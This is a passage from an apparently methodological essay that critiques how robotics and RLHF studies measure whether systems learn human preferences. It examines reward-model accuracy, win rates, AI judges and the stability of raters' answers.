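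| Task | Alignment with reward collected | Reward in training with reward in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving among people | .41 | .44 |
| Driving on a road | .45 | .48 |
| Serving drinks | .45 | .80 |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the first task, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −.30 to .96, depending on the simulated user and the layout. For one user, estimates with an alignment of about .95 yielded less than a quarter of the reward on a normalised scale. Training reward was a much better guide for serving drinks than for the other tasks, but even in that task the correlation was sometimes negative.

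These estimates were random draws rather than the output of a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm's estimates would be closer to the truth and perhaps err in typical directions, so its correlations could be higher or lower. The simulations therefore show that the two measures can diverge in ordinary tasks, but the paper did not study how often this has misled published comparisons.

Random draws are still a useful baseline for judging a high alignment. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, two unrelated sets of eight weights will have an alignment of about .75 on average. If a paper reports an alignment of .85 for weights of this kind, that is only about .10 higher than guessing would achieve on average.

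Of the two measures, reward is closer to what a user would notice, provided the researchers test it in several layouts they did not use for training. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend this, and suggest choosing some test layouts because they are likely to expose errors.

Even a perfect score in every layout would not show whether the method works on people. A simulated user meets Borsboom's conditions by design, because it has a preference and the preference produces its answers. It also usually answers according to the logit choice model, the same formula the algorithm uses to interpret them. Simulation can show that an algorithm recovers preferences of the form it assumes. An algorithm that fails this test is unlikely to do better with people, but passing it is no evidence that people's preferences have that form.

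### When real participants receive their preferences

Some researchers apply the same measures to real people by giving participants a preference whose weights are known. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, a study in which a robot fetches pizza ingredients and a person puts them together. Of the eight weights that describe how the person wants to work, six concern the order of the ingredients and two concern how many may be on the shared workspace at once. The robot learns from what the person does and from buttons she can press to approve or reject its actions.

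The distance between the learned and the true weights was .15 after ten pizzas with simulated users, and .849 after three pizzas with 21 real people. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the simulated users made more pizzas and gave feedback at every step, while people pressed the buttons when they felt like it. But the gap is large, and the main finding was also less certain with real people. Combining actions with button presses was clearly better than using either alone in simulation, but among real people the overall test for a difference between the methods gave p = .07, and Candon and colleagues advise caution.

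They also calculated how often a robot using the learned weights would depart from the best action. For the real participants, this was 36 percent with both kinds of feedback and 33 percent with actions alone, although using both had come closer to the true weights. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but they match the pattern Wilde and Alonso-Mora warn about, where the estimate with the better weights does not produce the better behaviour.

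An experimenter explained a set of preferences, had each participant select one, and went through hypothetical cases to make sure the participant understood it. The study treated this selection as the participant's "true" weights. People may have picked the preference they liked best or the one that was easiest to remember. In either case, the study measured how well the robot recovered the selection, which may differ from how the participant would want to make a pizza at home.

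Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) assigned the preference themselves in *CRED*. CRED is a method for deciding which pairs of robot paths to show a person. It samples several sets of weights that fit the person's answers so far, works out what the robot would do under each, and looks for the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. It can also change the surroundings to make the comparison more informative, such as by moving objects on a table or turning a grass path into gravel.

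In the study, 25 participants answered six queries per task. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table, and the experimenters told participants that it should avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot chose a route, and they told participants that it should avoid asphalt roads. The study measured the correlation between the rewards the robot had learned and those the experimenters had written down. CRED's median correlation was .97 for the table and .78 for the delivery route, compared with .75 and .57 for the better of two rival methods.

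This is a reasonable test of whether people can communicate a goal to a robot in six answers, since people, unlike a simulated user, may misread a picture or lose concentration. But the experimenters chose the goal and did not ask participants what they themselves would want. Some scores in the table task were far below the rest, and Tung and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have followed the instructions. If the study had measured people's own preferences, there would have been no such instructions to follow, and an unusual answer could have been the most informative one.

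The assigned weights were also more detailed than the instructions. For the delivery route they were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −.1 each for paved ground and concrete. The experimenters mentioned that grass might waste energy, but participants could not have known these numbers. A participant who took the instruction literally might have cared only about asphalt. If the five features vary equally and independently, her rewards would correlate 5/√30.02, or .91, with the assigned ones. A robot that learned exactly what she wanted would then score .91, and the difference would be counted as error.

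### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Researchers can measure agreement accuracy without knowing the true weights, so they can use it to study people's own preferences. Log-likelihood, a related measure, also accounts for the model's confidence, so a wrong prediction made with 90 percent confidence lowers the score more than one made with 60 percent.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider such measures suitable for user studies but note that they depend on the choices in the test. In their two-feature example, suppose one path is one unit shorter and the other is x units smoother. A user with weights [.5, .5] takes the shorter path when x is below 1. Estimate B, with weights [.6, .4], predicts that she takes it when x is below 1.5. The prediction is therefore wrong only when x is between 1 and 1.5.

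If the test contains no such pairs, B predicts every choice correctly even though its weights are wrong. If one path in every pair is both shorter and smoother, any positive weights will give the right predictions. A reader should therefore look for test pairs that force a trade-off between the features the paper says the model has learned to weigh.

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) combined prediction with a blind comparison. Its system plans the movements of a robot that feeds people, and learns what a particular user likes within fixed safety constraints. In an online study, 60 participants went through five imagined meals, such as french fries alone or raw vegetables with a friend. For each meal, the system chose a dip, a plate position, a signal for the next bite and whether the robot should speak, among other things.

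Participants first saw two sets of choices, labeled "Option A" and "Option B". One came from the learning system and the other from a version that never learned, in random order. Participants rated which they preferred on a five-point scale. After rating them, they stated their ideal dip, signal and amount of speech, and judged from pictures whether the robot would block their view. The system learned from these answers before it chose for the next meal.

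From the second meal onwards, participants preferred the learning system's choices (p < .005 for each meal), and its choices of dip, signal and speech matched their stated ideals more and more often. These results support a claim about the participants' own preferences better than CRED's correlations do, because the participants themselves supplied the standard for judging the system. They also compared two options in one measure and named an ideal in the other, so the agreement between the two measures is a first step towards convergent validity.

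It is only a first step, because participants gave both kinds of answer on the same website within about 15 minutes. The random labels hid which system had made the choices, but participants could still see the choices, so someone who had just asked for ketchup might favour the option with ketchup to be consistent.

The comparison system was also fairly easy to beat. It had a language model's general knowledge, such as that peanut butter is odd with fries, but it learned nothing from the participants' answers. A system could beat it just by learning what most participants like. Silver and colleagues reply that tastes varied widely, with 29 different sequences of dip choices among the 60 people. This variety makes real personalisation likely. A stricter test would show each participant one set of choices learned from their own answers and another learned from someone else's.

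Almost all the participants in the study imagined the meals instead of eating them. One participant ate the fifth meal with the real robot, which moved the plate, and later a drink, to keep the view clear. Of the 60 online participants, 47 had never been fed by someone else as adults, so they had to guess whether they would rather open their mouth or press a button for the next bite. The study supports a level 1 claim about what people say they would want at imagined meals. Researchers would have to test the claim at real meals with people who need help eating before extending it to them.

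### Finding out what users rated

What a user's rating shows depends on what she was judging, even though ratings seem the most direct evidence because they come from the user herself. For example, CRED's participants found its pairs of paths easier to compare than those of the rival methods, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 against 4.5 and 5. Those ratings measure how easy the questions were to answer, and a robot can still learn the wrong thing from the answers to easy questions.

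In *Improving through Interaction* (2025), Dennler, Shi and colleagues tested a new way of choosing which robot behaviours a user should rank. With simulated users, they calculated alignment and regret. They also had 14 real people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to gesture. They could not calculate the same measures for these participants because, as they explain, nobody can observe a person's underlying preferences directly. Instead, they asked the participants how well the robot had adapted to them, how easy the method was to use, and which of three methods they liked best.

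The new method came first, with an average rank of 1.48 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). The method that picks behaviours purely for the information that ranking them would provide came last, at .63. In simulations with few features, however, it had been the most accurate of the three. Its alignment was .928 with four features and .849 with eight, compared with .882 and .810 for the new method. The real tasks had four and six features.

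Dennler and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The most informative behaviours are often not very good ones, so users see little improvement even while the robot's estimate gets better. If so, the ratings reflect what teaching the robot was like, which matters a great deal if people are to use it, but not necessarily how much the robot learned. Nobody knows which method learned these 14 people's preferences best. Participants could press a button to watch the behaviour the robot predicted they would like most, and a rating of that behaviour would have been more relevant to that question.

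The ratings were even further removed from the robot's behaviour in a study of robots that navigate around people. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns spoken or written wishes into robot behaviour. A language model first turns a wish such as "keep clear of my path" into a rule for a particular kind of situation. A second step turns the rules into four weights, for efficiency, speed, distance from people and distance from objects. A controller then moves the robot according to these weights.

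In the user study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how they wanted a robot to move there. Two language models turned the descriptions into rules, and participants rated the results on a seven-point scale. The rules received average ratings of 6.35 and 6.08 for ease of interpretation. Participants also judged whether the system had picked relevant rules and explained its weights clearly. The study did not have the robot act on the rules. The ratings therefore show that people found the written rules and explanations acceptable, but not whether the robot would move as they wanted.

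Sethuraman and colleagues tested the later steps separately. For 27 scenes, they compared the language models' weights with target weights they wrote by hand. The best model was off by an average of .10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran a real robot five times under each setting in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. When they told it to keep away from people in the office, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres. So the controller responds to the weights in the right direction, but no participant judged whether the extra distance was enough.

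In the kitchen runs, the researchers defined efficiency as a short route. With the efficiency setting, the robot's average path shrank from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from .24 to .09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14. The robot had followed the preference by the researchers' measure, but a person who asked for efficiency because she was in a hurry would probably disagree.

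## Find out what a language-model study measured

Most claims that chatbots have learned human preferences rest on people choosing the better of two outputs, a task that grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training a simulated robot or game player to maximise it. In the benchmark tasks, they hid the true reward, such as an Atari game's score, from the system and used it only to grade the result.

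A program supplied many of the judgements. In one version of the benchmark experiments, it always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also used only this program when they tested the effect of removing parts of the method. In the other version, contractors made 700 comparisons for most of the eight robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of the seven games, while one of the researchers judged the clips for two robotics tasks. The researchers made all the judgements for a few new behaviours, such as a backflip, which had no true reward to grade against.

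Even the contractors chose the clip that better fitted a one- or two-sentence description of the task, rather than following their own wishes. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers' instructions were to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the robot then did better than it had when a program judged the clips. The experiments are good evidence that people can convey a described goal to a learning system by comparing clips, but not that the system learned what those people wanted.

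### One judgement, from prompt to score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Suppose an OpenAI customer types the prompt "Write a story about a wise frog", and the model writes between four and nine stories. One of about 40 contractors, called labellers, reads them with the company's instructions in mind. She rates each story's quality from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contains violent content. Then she ranks the stories from best to worst.

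Software splits her ranking into pairs and drops the ties. Nine stories give up to 36 pairs, so a dataset contains far fewer separate acts of judgement than its number of comparisons suggests. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the reward model's score for the story she ranked higher, r_rejected is its score for the other one, and σ turns the difference into the Bradley–Terry probability (with β = 1) that she would rank them that way. When the model's score for story A is one unit higher than for story B, the loss is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

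The formula doesn't use her quality ratings, yes-or-no answers or reasons. The absolute level of the rewards doesn't matter either, since adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged. A high reward therefore doesn't show that she liked a story, because she may have thought all nine were bad and ranked the least bad one first.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward model was 72.4 percent accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers who had also supplied training data. A prediction counted as correct when the output the labeller preferred received the higher reward.

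### Whose preferences InstructGPT follows

To test whether the reward model could predict the preferences of labellers it hadn't been trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on data from four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6 percent, so most of what the model had learned was common to the labellers. But all the labellers had passed a screening test that favoured people whose rankings agreed with the researchers' own, so the result extends only to other labellers of the same kind and not to the public.

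Labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the model predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller's choices would have. A model might be able to do better. If each labeller independently gives the majority's answer with probability p on every pair, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to .726 gives a p of about .84, so a model that always predicted the majority's answer would be right about 84 percent of the time.

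Labellers whom OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, even more often than the screened labellers did. Screening therefore can't fully explain the agreement, and shared instructions may be part of the reason. Agreement among people doing the same task is better evidence of reliability than of validity. Only asking the same labellers the same questions again can show whether their disagreements reflect different preferences or careless answers.

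The instructions asked labellers to work out what whoever wrote the prompt wanted, and to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something dangerous, a labeller who followed both sets of instructions might rank a useful answer above a refusal during training and below it in the evaluation, even though her own preferences had not changed.

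Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Ouyang and colleagues say that their model mostly follows the preferences of labellers and researchers. The instructions, the paid job and the employer all influenced the labellers' preferences, and the researchers wrote those instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also had an influence because they supplied most of the prompts for the reward model. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers state that they don't claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

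### Accuracy, win rates, ratings and votes

Papers and company announcements use four kinds of score, which record different people's judgements.

| Score | What it counts | Whose judgement it records |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement accuracy | How often a reward model predicts a choice correctly | The annotators who made the choices, under their instructions |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers one system's output to another's | The judge, who may be a labeller, a user or another AI model |
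| Scalar rating | The points someone gives to a single output | The person who rated it |
| Public votes | Visitors' choices between two systems | The people who chose to vote |

Agreement accuracy measures a reward model, while the other scores usually measure a chatbot. A chatbot can score well for reasons unrelated to anyone's particular preferences, such as knowing more facts.

Win rates also depend on the opponent. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85 percent of the time over those of GPT-3, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Without such help, GPT-3 sometimes didn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. A system can win a comparison like that by attempting the task, even if it has learned little about what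 people value.

Unlike a win rate, a rating can show that both outputs are poor. But people find it hard to give consistent scores, which is mainly why Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons.

Public votes come from sites such as Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and can declare a tie. Companies also show their users two answers during everyday use. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers were so similar that a choice between them would reveal little about the user's preferences. Someone who votes on answers to her own question knows better than a hired labeller what she wanted. But voters choose to take part, so they may differ from the people a claim is about.

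### From pairwise choices to human values

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists six presumptions, meaning premises that researchers rely on in practice but rarely state.

| Presumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Finite data are enough to find the best behaviour in a complex setting | Unlike a game, an open question may have no best answer that anyone can specify |
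| Reward functions work even though preferences shift with time and context | A labeller's standards may change over hundreds of comparisons |
| Pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values | A choice does not record the reason for it |
| One model can represent many people's preferences by combining them | People may want opposite things |
| The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it | The reward model starts as a language model, which already has biases of its own |
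| Training extracts users' preferences uniformly | The model may fit some topics or people better than others |

Different claims depend on different presumptions. "The model predicted 73 of her next 100 picks" depends on none of them. A claim about next month depends on the presumption about shifting preferences, and a claim about "people" depends on the presumption about combining preferences. Inferring values from choices also depends on the presumption that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for values.

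A failure to represent disagreement can be hard to notice. If 60 of 100 labellers firmly prefer answer A and 40 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(60/40), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same difference if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each picked A 60 percent of the time. A reader therefore can't tell from the reward whether the group is divided or just doesn't care much.

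Lambert and colleagues argue mainly from the history of economics, philosophy and control theory, and they do not measure how often the presumptions fail. A developer can use RLHF without believing the presumptions, since a reward model can make a chatbot more useful without representing anyone's values. The paper uses the term "reward model" because it fits the model's role in training better than a name suggesting that the model accurately represents human values.

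### Tests of personalised reward models

More recent benchmarks test whether a reward model can predict what a particular user prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with users' questions, each with a rubric of points that a satisfying answer for that user should address. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it. A reward model passes an item if it rates the answer that follows the rubric higher. The best model passed 75.94 percent of items in its best subject area.

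Five annotators, not the users themselves, checked these answers against the rubrics, so the test measures whether an answer fits a written description of what a user needs. By default, the models being tested did not see the user's history, because most reward models aren't trained to use it. A model that knows nothing about a user cannot have learned her individual preferences. Ma and colleagues attribute its score to overlap between the rubrics and what people generally like.

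The paired answers differ in helpfulness as well as personal fit. On questions about society and culture, annotators rated the answers that followed the rubric 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the others 4.30. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

When researchers use people's own ratings, personal information has added little so far. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people first described what they wanted from AI and then rated chatbots' answers to their own prompts from 1 to 100. Participants had no guidelines for what counts as a good answer (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), so their ratings are closer to their own preferences than the InstructGPT labellers' rankings are to theirs.

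Chen and colleagues tested how well they could predict which of two answers a participant had rated higher. Personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of participants in general raised it by 1.11 points. They also report that *PRISM-X* (2026), which trained models on individuals' judgements, found only marginal gains over pooling everyone's. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between participants, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate them well, so the small gains don't mean people all want the same thing.

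### AI judges in place of people

Human judgements are expensive, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The mix of human and AI judgements used for the latest models is not public. An AI judge is usually a language model that reads two answers and picks one. Researchers use its picks to train or grade another model.

A person's click is indirect evidence of her preference, and an AI judge's pick is even less direct, because it is at best a prediction of her click. Suppose a judge agrees with the woman in the opening case on 80 percent of pairs, and a reward model agrees with the judge on 90 percent. The reward model could agree with her on anywhere from 70 to 90 percent of pairs, and would agree on 74 percent if the two kinds of error were independent. A paper that reports only the 90 percent doesn't show how often the reward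 model agrees with her.

The direction of an AI judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose people prefer chatbot X in half of all pairs and chatbot Y in the other half, and the judge agrees with them 80 percent of the time. If its errors favour each chatbot equally often, X's measured win rate will be 50 percent, which is correct. If the errors all favour X, its measured win rate will be 70 percent.

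People and AI judges can also make the same errors. Chen and colleagues cite several studies that found biases common to both, such as favoring longer answers. A shared bias helps a judge predict clicks without making those clicks better evidence of what people want.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) used a language model to sort texts rather than judge answers. They coded which values 1,500 PRISM participants mentioned in their descriptions of how AI should behave. One person and the model coded all the descriptions, and a second person coded a tenth of them. On that tenth, the two people agreed with a kappa of .49, and human–model agreement was .55.

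By that measure, the model could replace a human coder. Nine of the ten most common values were the same in both sets of results, so the model's output would be good evidence of which values people mention most. But the model assigned codes more freely, so its counts were systematically higher and would be poor evidence of how many people mention each value. The agreement may be slightly inflated because the first coder saw the model's results before finishing the main coding.

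An AI judge's choices can be good evidence of human preferences if researchers check them against those of the relevant people, on a random sample of the same kind of response pairs, and report which way the judge errs. The errors also have to be small compared with the claimed difference. A judge that passed this check on summaries of news articles would need a new check for advice about quarrels at work.

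Some questions don't need a human judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can reliably check the first letters, and its result is good evidence of whether the model followed that instruction, though a reader might still prefer a poem that didn't follow it.

### What annotators rate and what people ask for

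A study can record choices accurately and still miss much of what people care about. The descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed suggest what it might miss. English-speaking crowdworkers each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave and what it should avoid. They came from 75 countries, though the 1,396 whom Chen and colleagues studied lived in only 35.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent of participants. Friendliness and care came next at 23 percent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each, and safety at 21 percent. Eighteen percent objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions.

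OpenAI's 2022 criteria of "helpful, truthful and harmless" cover much of this, but participants meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, with sources. Others wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims or claims they thought were being censored. OpenAI told its labellers that a truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. On a disputed question, two participants who both asked for truth might choose different answers, and the label "truthful" would not show why.

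Other wishes conflict between participants. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed views. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, so it can't satisfy both sides.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that pairwise comparisons cannot capture conditional preferences, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it. This seems too strong, because the reward model's input includes the prompt. The model could learn the condition from comparisons that include prompts with and without such a request, but a dataset may contain few prompts of one kind.

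*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the two kinds of data more directly. It counts keywords in PRISM participants' survey answers and in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from Nvidia.

| Theme | Annotators' reasons | PRISM survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
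| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

The annotators may have cared about tone without mentioning it, since someone comparing two polite answers has no reason to bring up politeness. But choices between such answers contain almost no information about how much politeness matters, so a reward model trained on them has little basis for scoring a rude answer. The same applies to fairness and safety.

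The survey answers average 40 words and probably reflect what came to mind first, so they are not a complete list of what people value. Only 2 percent of participants asked for privacy, but the rest may have taken it for granted or not thought of it.

People who want the truth may also fail to recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. The researchers suggest that chatbots keep making false claims because current methods fail to identify what people want. Another explanation may be that developers know people want the truth but have not yet managed to build systems that reliably provide it.

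What people say they want has some connection with how they rate answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants who considered an attribute such as creativity relatively important gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants saw as strong in it. This is convergent evidence, because a survey and a rating task are different methods. The link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with chatbots' reputation for a different attribute, which is discriminant evidence. But the link was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in both priority and reputation added only about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale.

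## Check whether the answers express stable preferences

Agreement accuracy treats a person's click or rating as the right answer. A level 2 claim, that a model captures stable preferences, also requires that the person had a preference when answering and gives the same answer again when nothing relevant has changed. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied both conditions since the 1960s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their findings to preference data for chatbots.

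### How an answer can fail to express a preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A rater who has to score a chatbot's greeting may well give one. To detect non-attitudes, a researcher can ask the same question again once the person has had time to forget her first answer.

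People who do care about a question may still work out their answer only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. The woman who compares advice about a quarrel at work may think mainly of candour today and mainly of her job tomorrow, depending on what the question brings to mind. To check for this, reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. In the best-known example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate.

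The preferences people express can also depend on whether they are asked to choose or to rate. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate both. If people who evaluate chatbot answers do this, a reward model fitted to their choices and another fitted to their ratings could rank the same two answers in opposite orders, even if each predicts its own kind of data well. Only a study that collects both choices and ratings for the same pairs can detect these reversals.

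Raters may also interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. Researchers can instead ask raters what they took the word to mean, or test whether groups who otherwise judge alike diverge on particular items, which psychologists call differential item functioning. If raters turn out to want different things, personalising the model may help, but if they only interpret the word differently, the instructions need rewriting.

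| Problem | Check | Result that points to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the same item in a later session | Her two answers agree about as often as chance |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item or reorder the options | Her answer follows the wording or the order |
| Preference reversal | Collect a choice and two ratings for the same pair | She chooses A but rates B higher |
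| Different readings of a criterion | Interview raters and compare groups item by item | People who otherwise judge alike diverge where that word matters |

A rewording test also needs some exact repeats for comparison, because people change some answers even when the wording stays the same. Exact repeats are cheap; in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

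### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Preference datasets rarely include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for similar prompts that the same person had happened to rate. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent.

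However, the chatbot's responses differed in 71 of those 136 pairs, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The responses were identical in the other 65, but to calculate how often identical responses got different scores, we would also need to know how many of all 683 pairs had identical responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt from the same chatbot more than once. One person wrote "Hello" and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified the Kanye West answer as a constructed preference because a reader could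 see it as either balanced or evasive. In all, they found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four cases of confusion about the task and one real but unsettled view.

The changed scores are good evidence of instability, but the labels given to them are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. This result mostly follows from their method, since they assigned the label partly by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. A careless rater with a real opinion could produce the same scores. Someone with no stable opinion of a greeting may still have stable views about advice.

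The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in it, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of those pairs, or 35.66 percent, which is their headline figure.

That figure overstates inconsistency, because only three of the seven prompt pairs are the same request in different words. The two prompts in each of the other four pairs should get different ratings. In one of these pairs, the first prompt is about how a middle school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Their average ratings were 28.4 and 51.1. A rater who gave those scores would count as inconsistent, even though the second prompt is more intrusive.

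About 106 of the 240 differences are of this kind: the rater scored the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider more harmful more than 15 points higher. (The paper defines its categories in two ways, and this count uses the appendix's definition, the only one that fits the published totals.)

On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2 percent of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points. This estimate is better but depends heavily on the prompts.

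| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average ratings | Differed by more than 15 | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 41.8% | 24.2% |

Most people rated the Goldman Sachs questions near zero, which left little room for a difference. In the reactor pair, one rater gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. But raters as a group also found one version worse, by 14.9 points on average. The wording may have caused this, or the two requests may be less equivalent than the one researcher who compared them thought. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the 29.2 percent also includes any variation that would have occurred with identical wording.

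### Harm verdicts after removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this analysis, dividing the variance of each rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores. They counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent. They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters from a group, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint.

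When the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) flipped from the verdicts of all raters, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but only the 17 flips result from removing the inconsistent raters. Some of these would probably flip with any random half of the raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. A comparison with random halves would show how many.

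The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to extreme, so a rater who carefully separates mild from serious privacy problems gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all 90.

The top of the scale may also distort the ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive. A ceiling can produce such a result even when raters are equally stable. Suppose two raters would each repeat their own scores exactly if asked again. The lenient one gives five prompts on one theme scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and five other prompts scores of 0, 10, 30, 50 and 70. The stricter one adds 15 points to every score but cannot go above 100, so she gives the theme 35, 55, 75, 95 and 100.

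The variance of the theme's scores is 1,000 for the lenient rater and 745 for the strict one. Across all ten prompts, it is 1,027 and 869. The ratio of the theme's variance to the overall variance is therefore .97 for the lenient rater and .86 for the strict one, which makes the strict rater look more consistent although neither ever changes her mind. Her average is 13.5 points higher, close to the real gap. The ratios differ by about .12, which is also more than the typical spread between raters of about .09 in Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model.

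The effect reverses for a theme with mostly mild prompts. If the other five prompts formed the theme, the strict rater would have the higher ratio, .94 against .80. A ceiling can therefore explain part of the gap only if the prompts with a theme were more harmful than the rest. That is plausible, since the language models that assigned the themes could leave a prompt without one. Recalculating the ratio without prompts near either end of the scale would test this directly.

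In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much of current RLHF practice models noise as signal. In an earlier abstract, they only raised the question of whether it does. The evidence supports the earlier wording better.

### Whether a changeable answer can still be informative

Defenders of current practice can reply that people with real preferences also change their answers. In random-utility models such as the logit model, how much someone likes an option varies from one occasion to the next. A rater who picks A over B 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A. She would give the same answer twice only 62.5 percent of the time (.75² + .25²), but a reward model trained on enough of her answers would represent the preference correctly.

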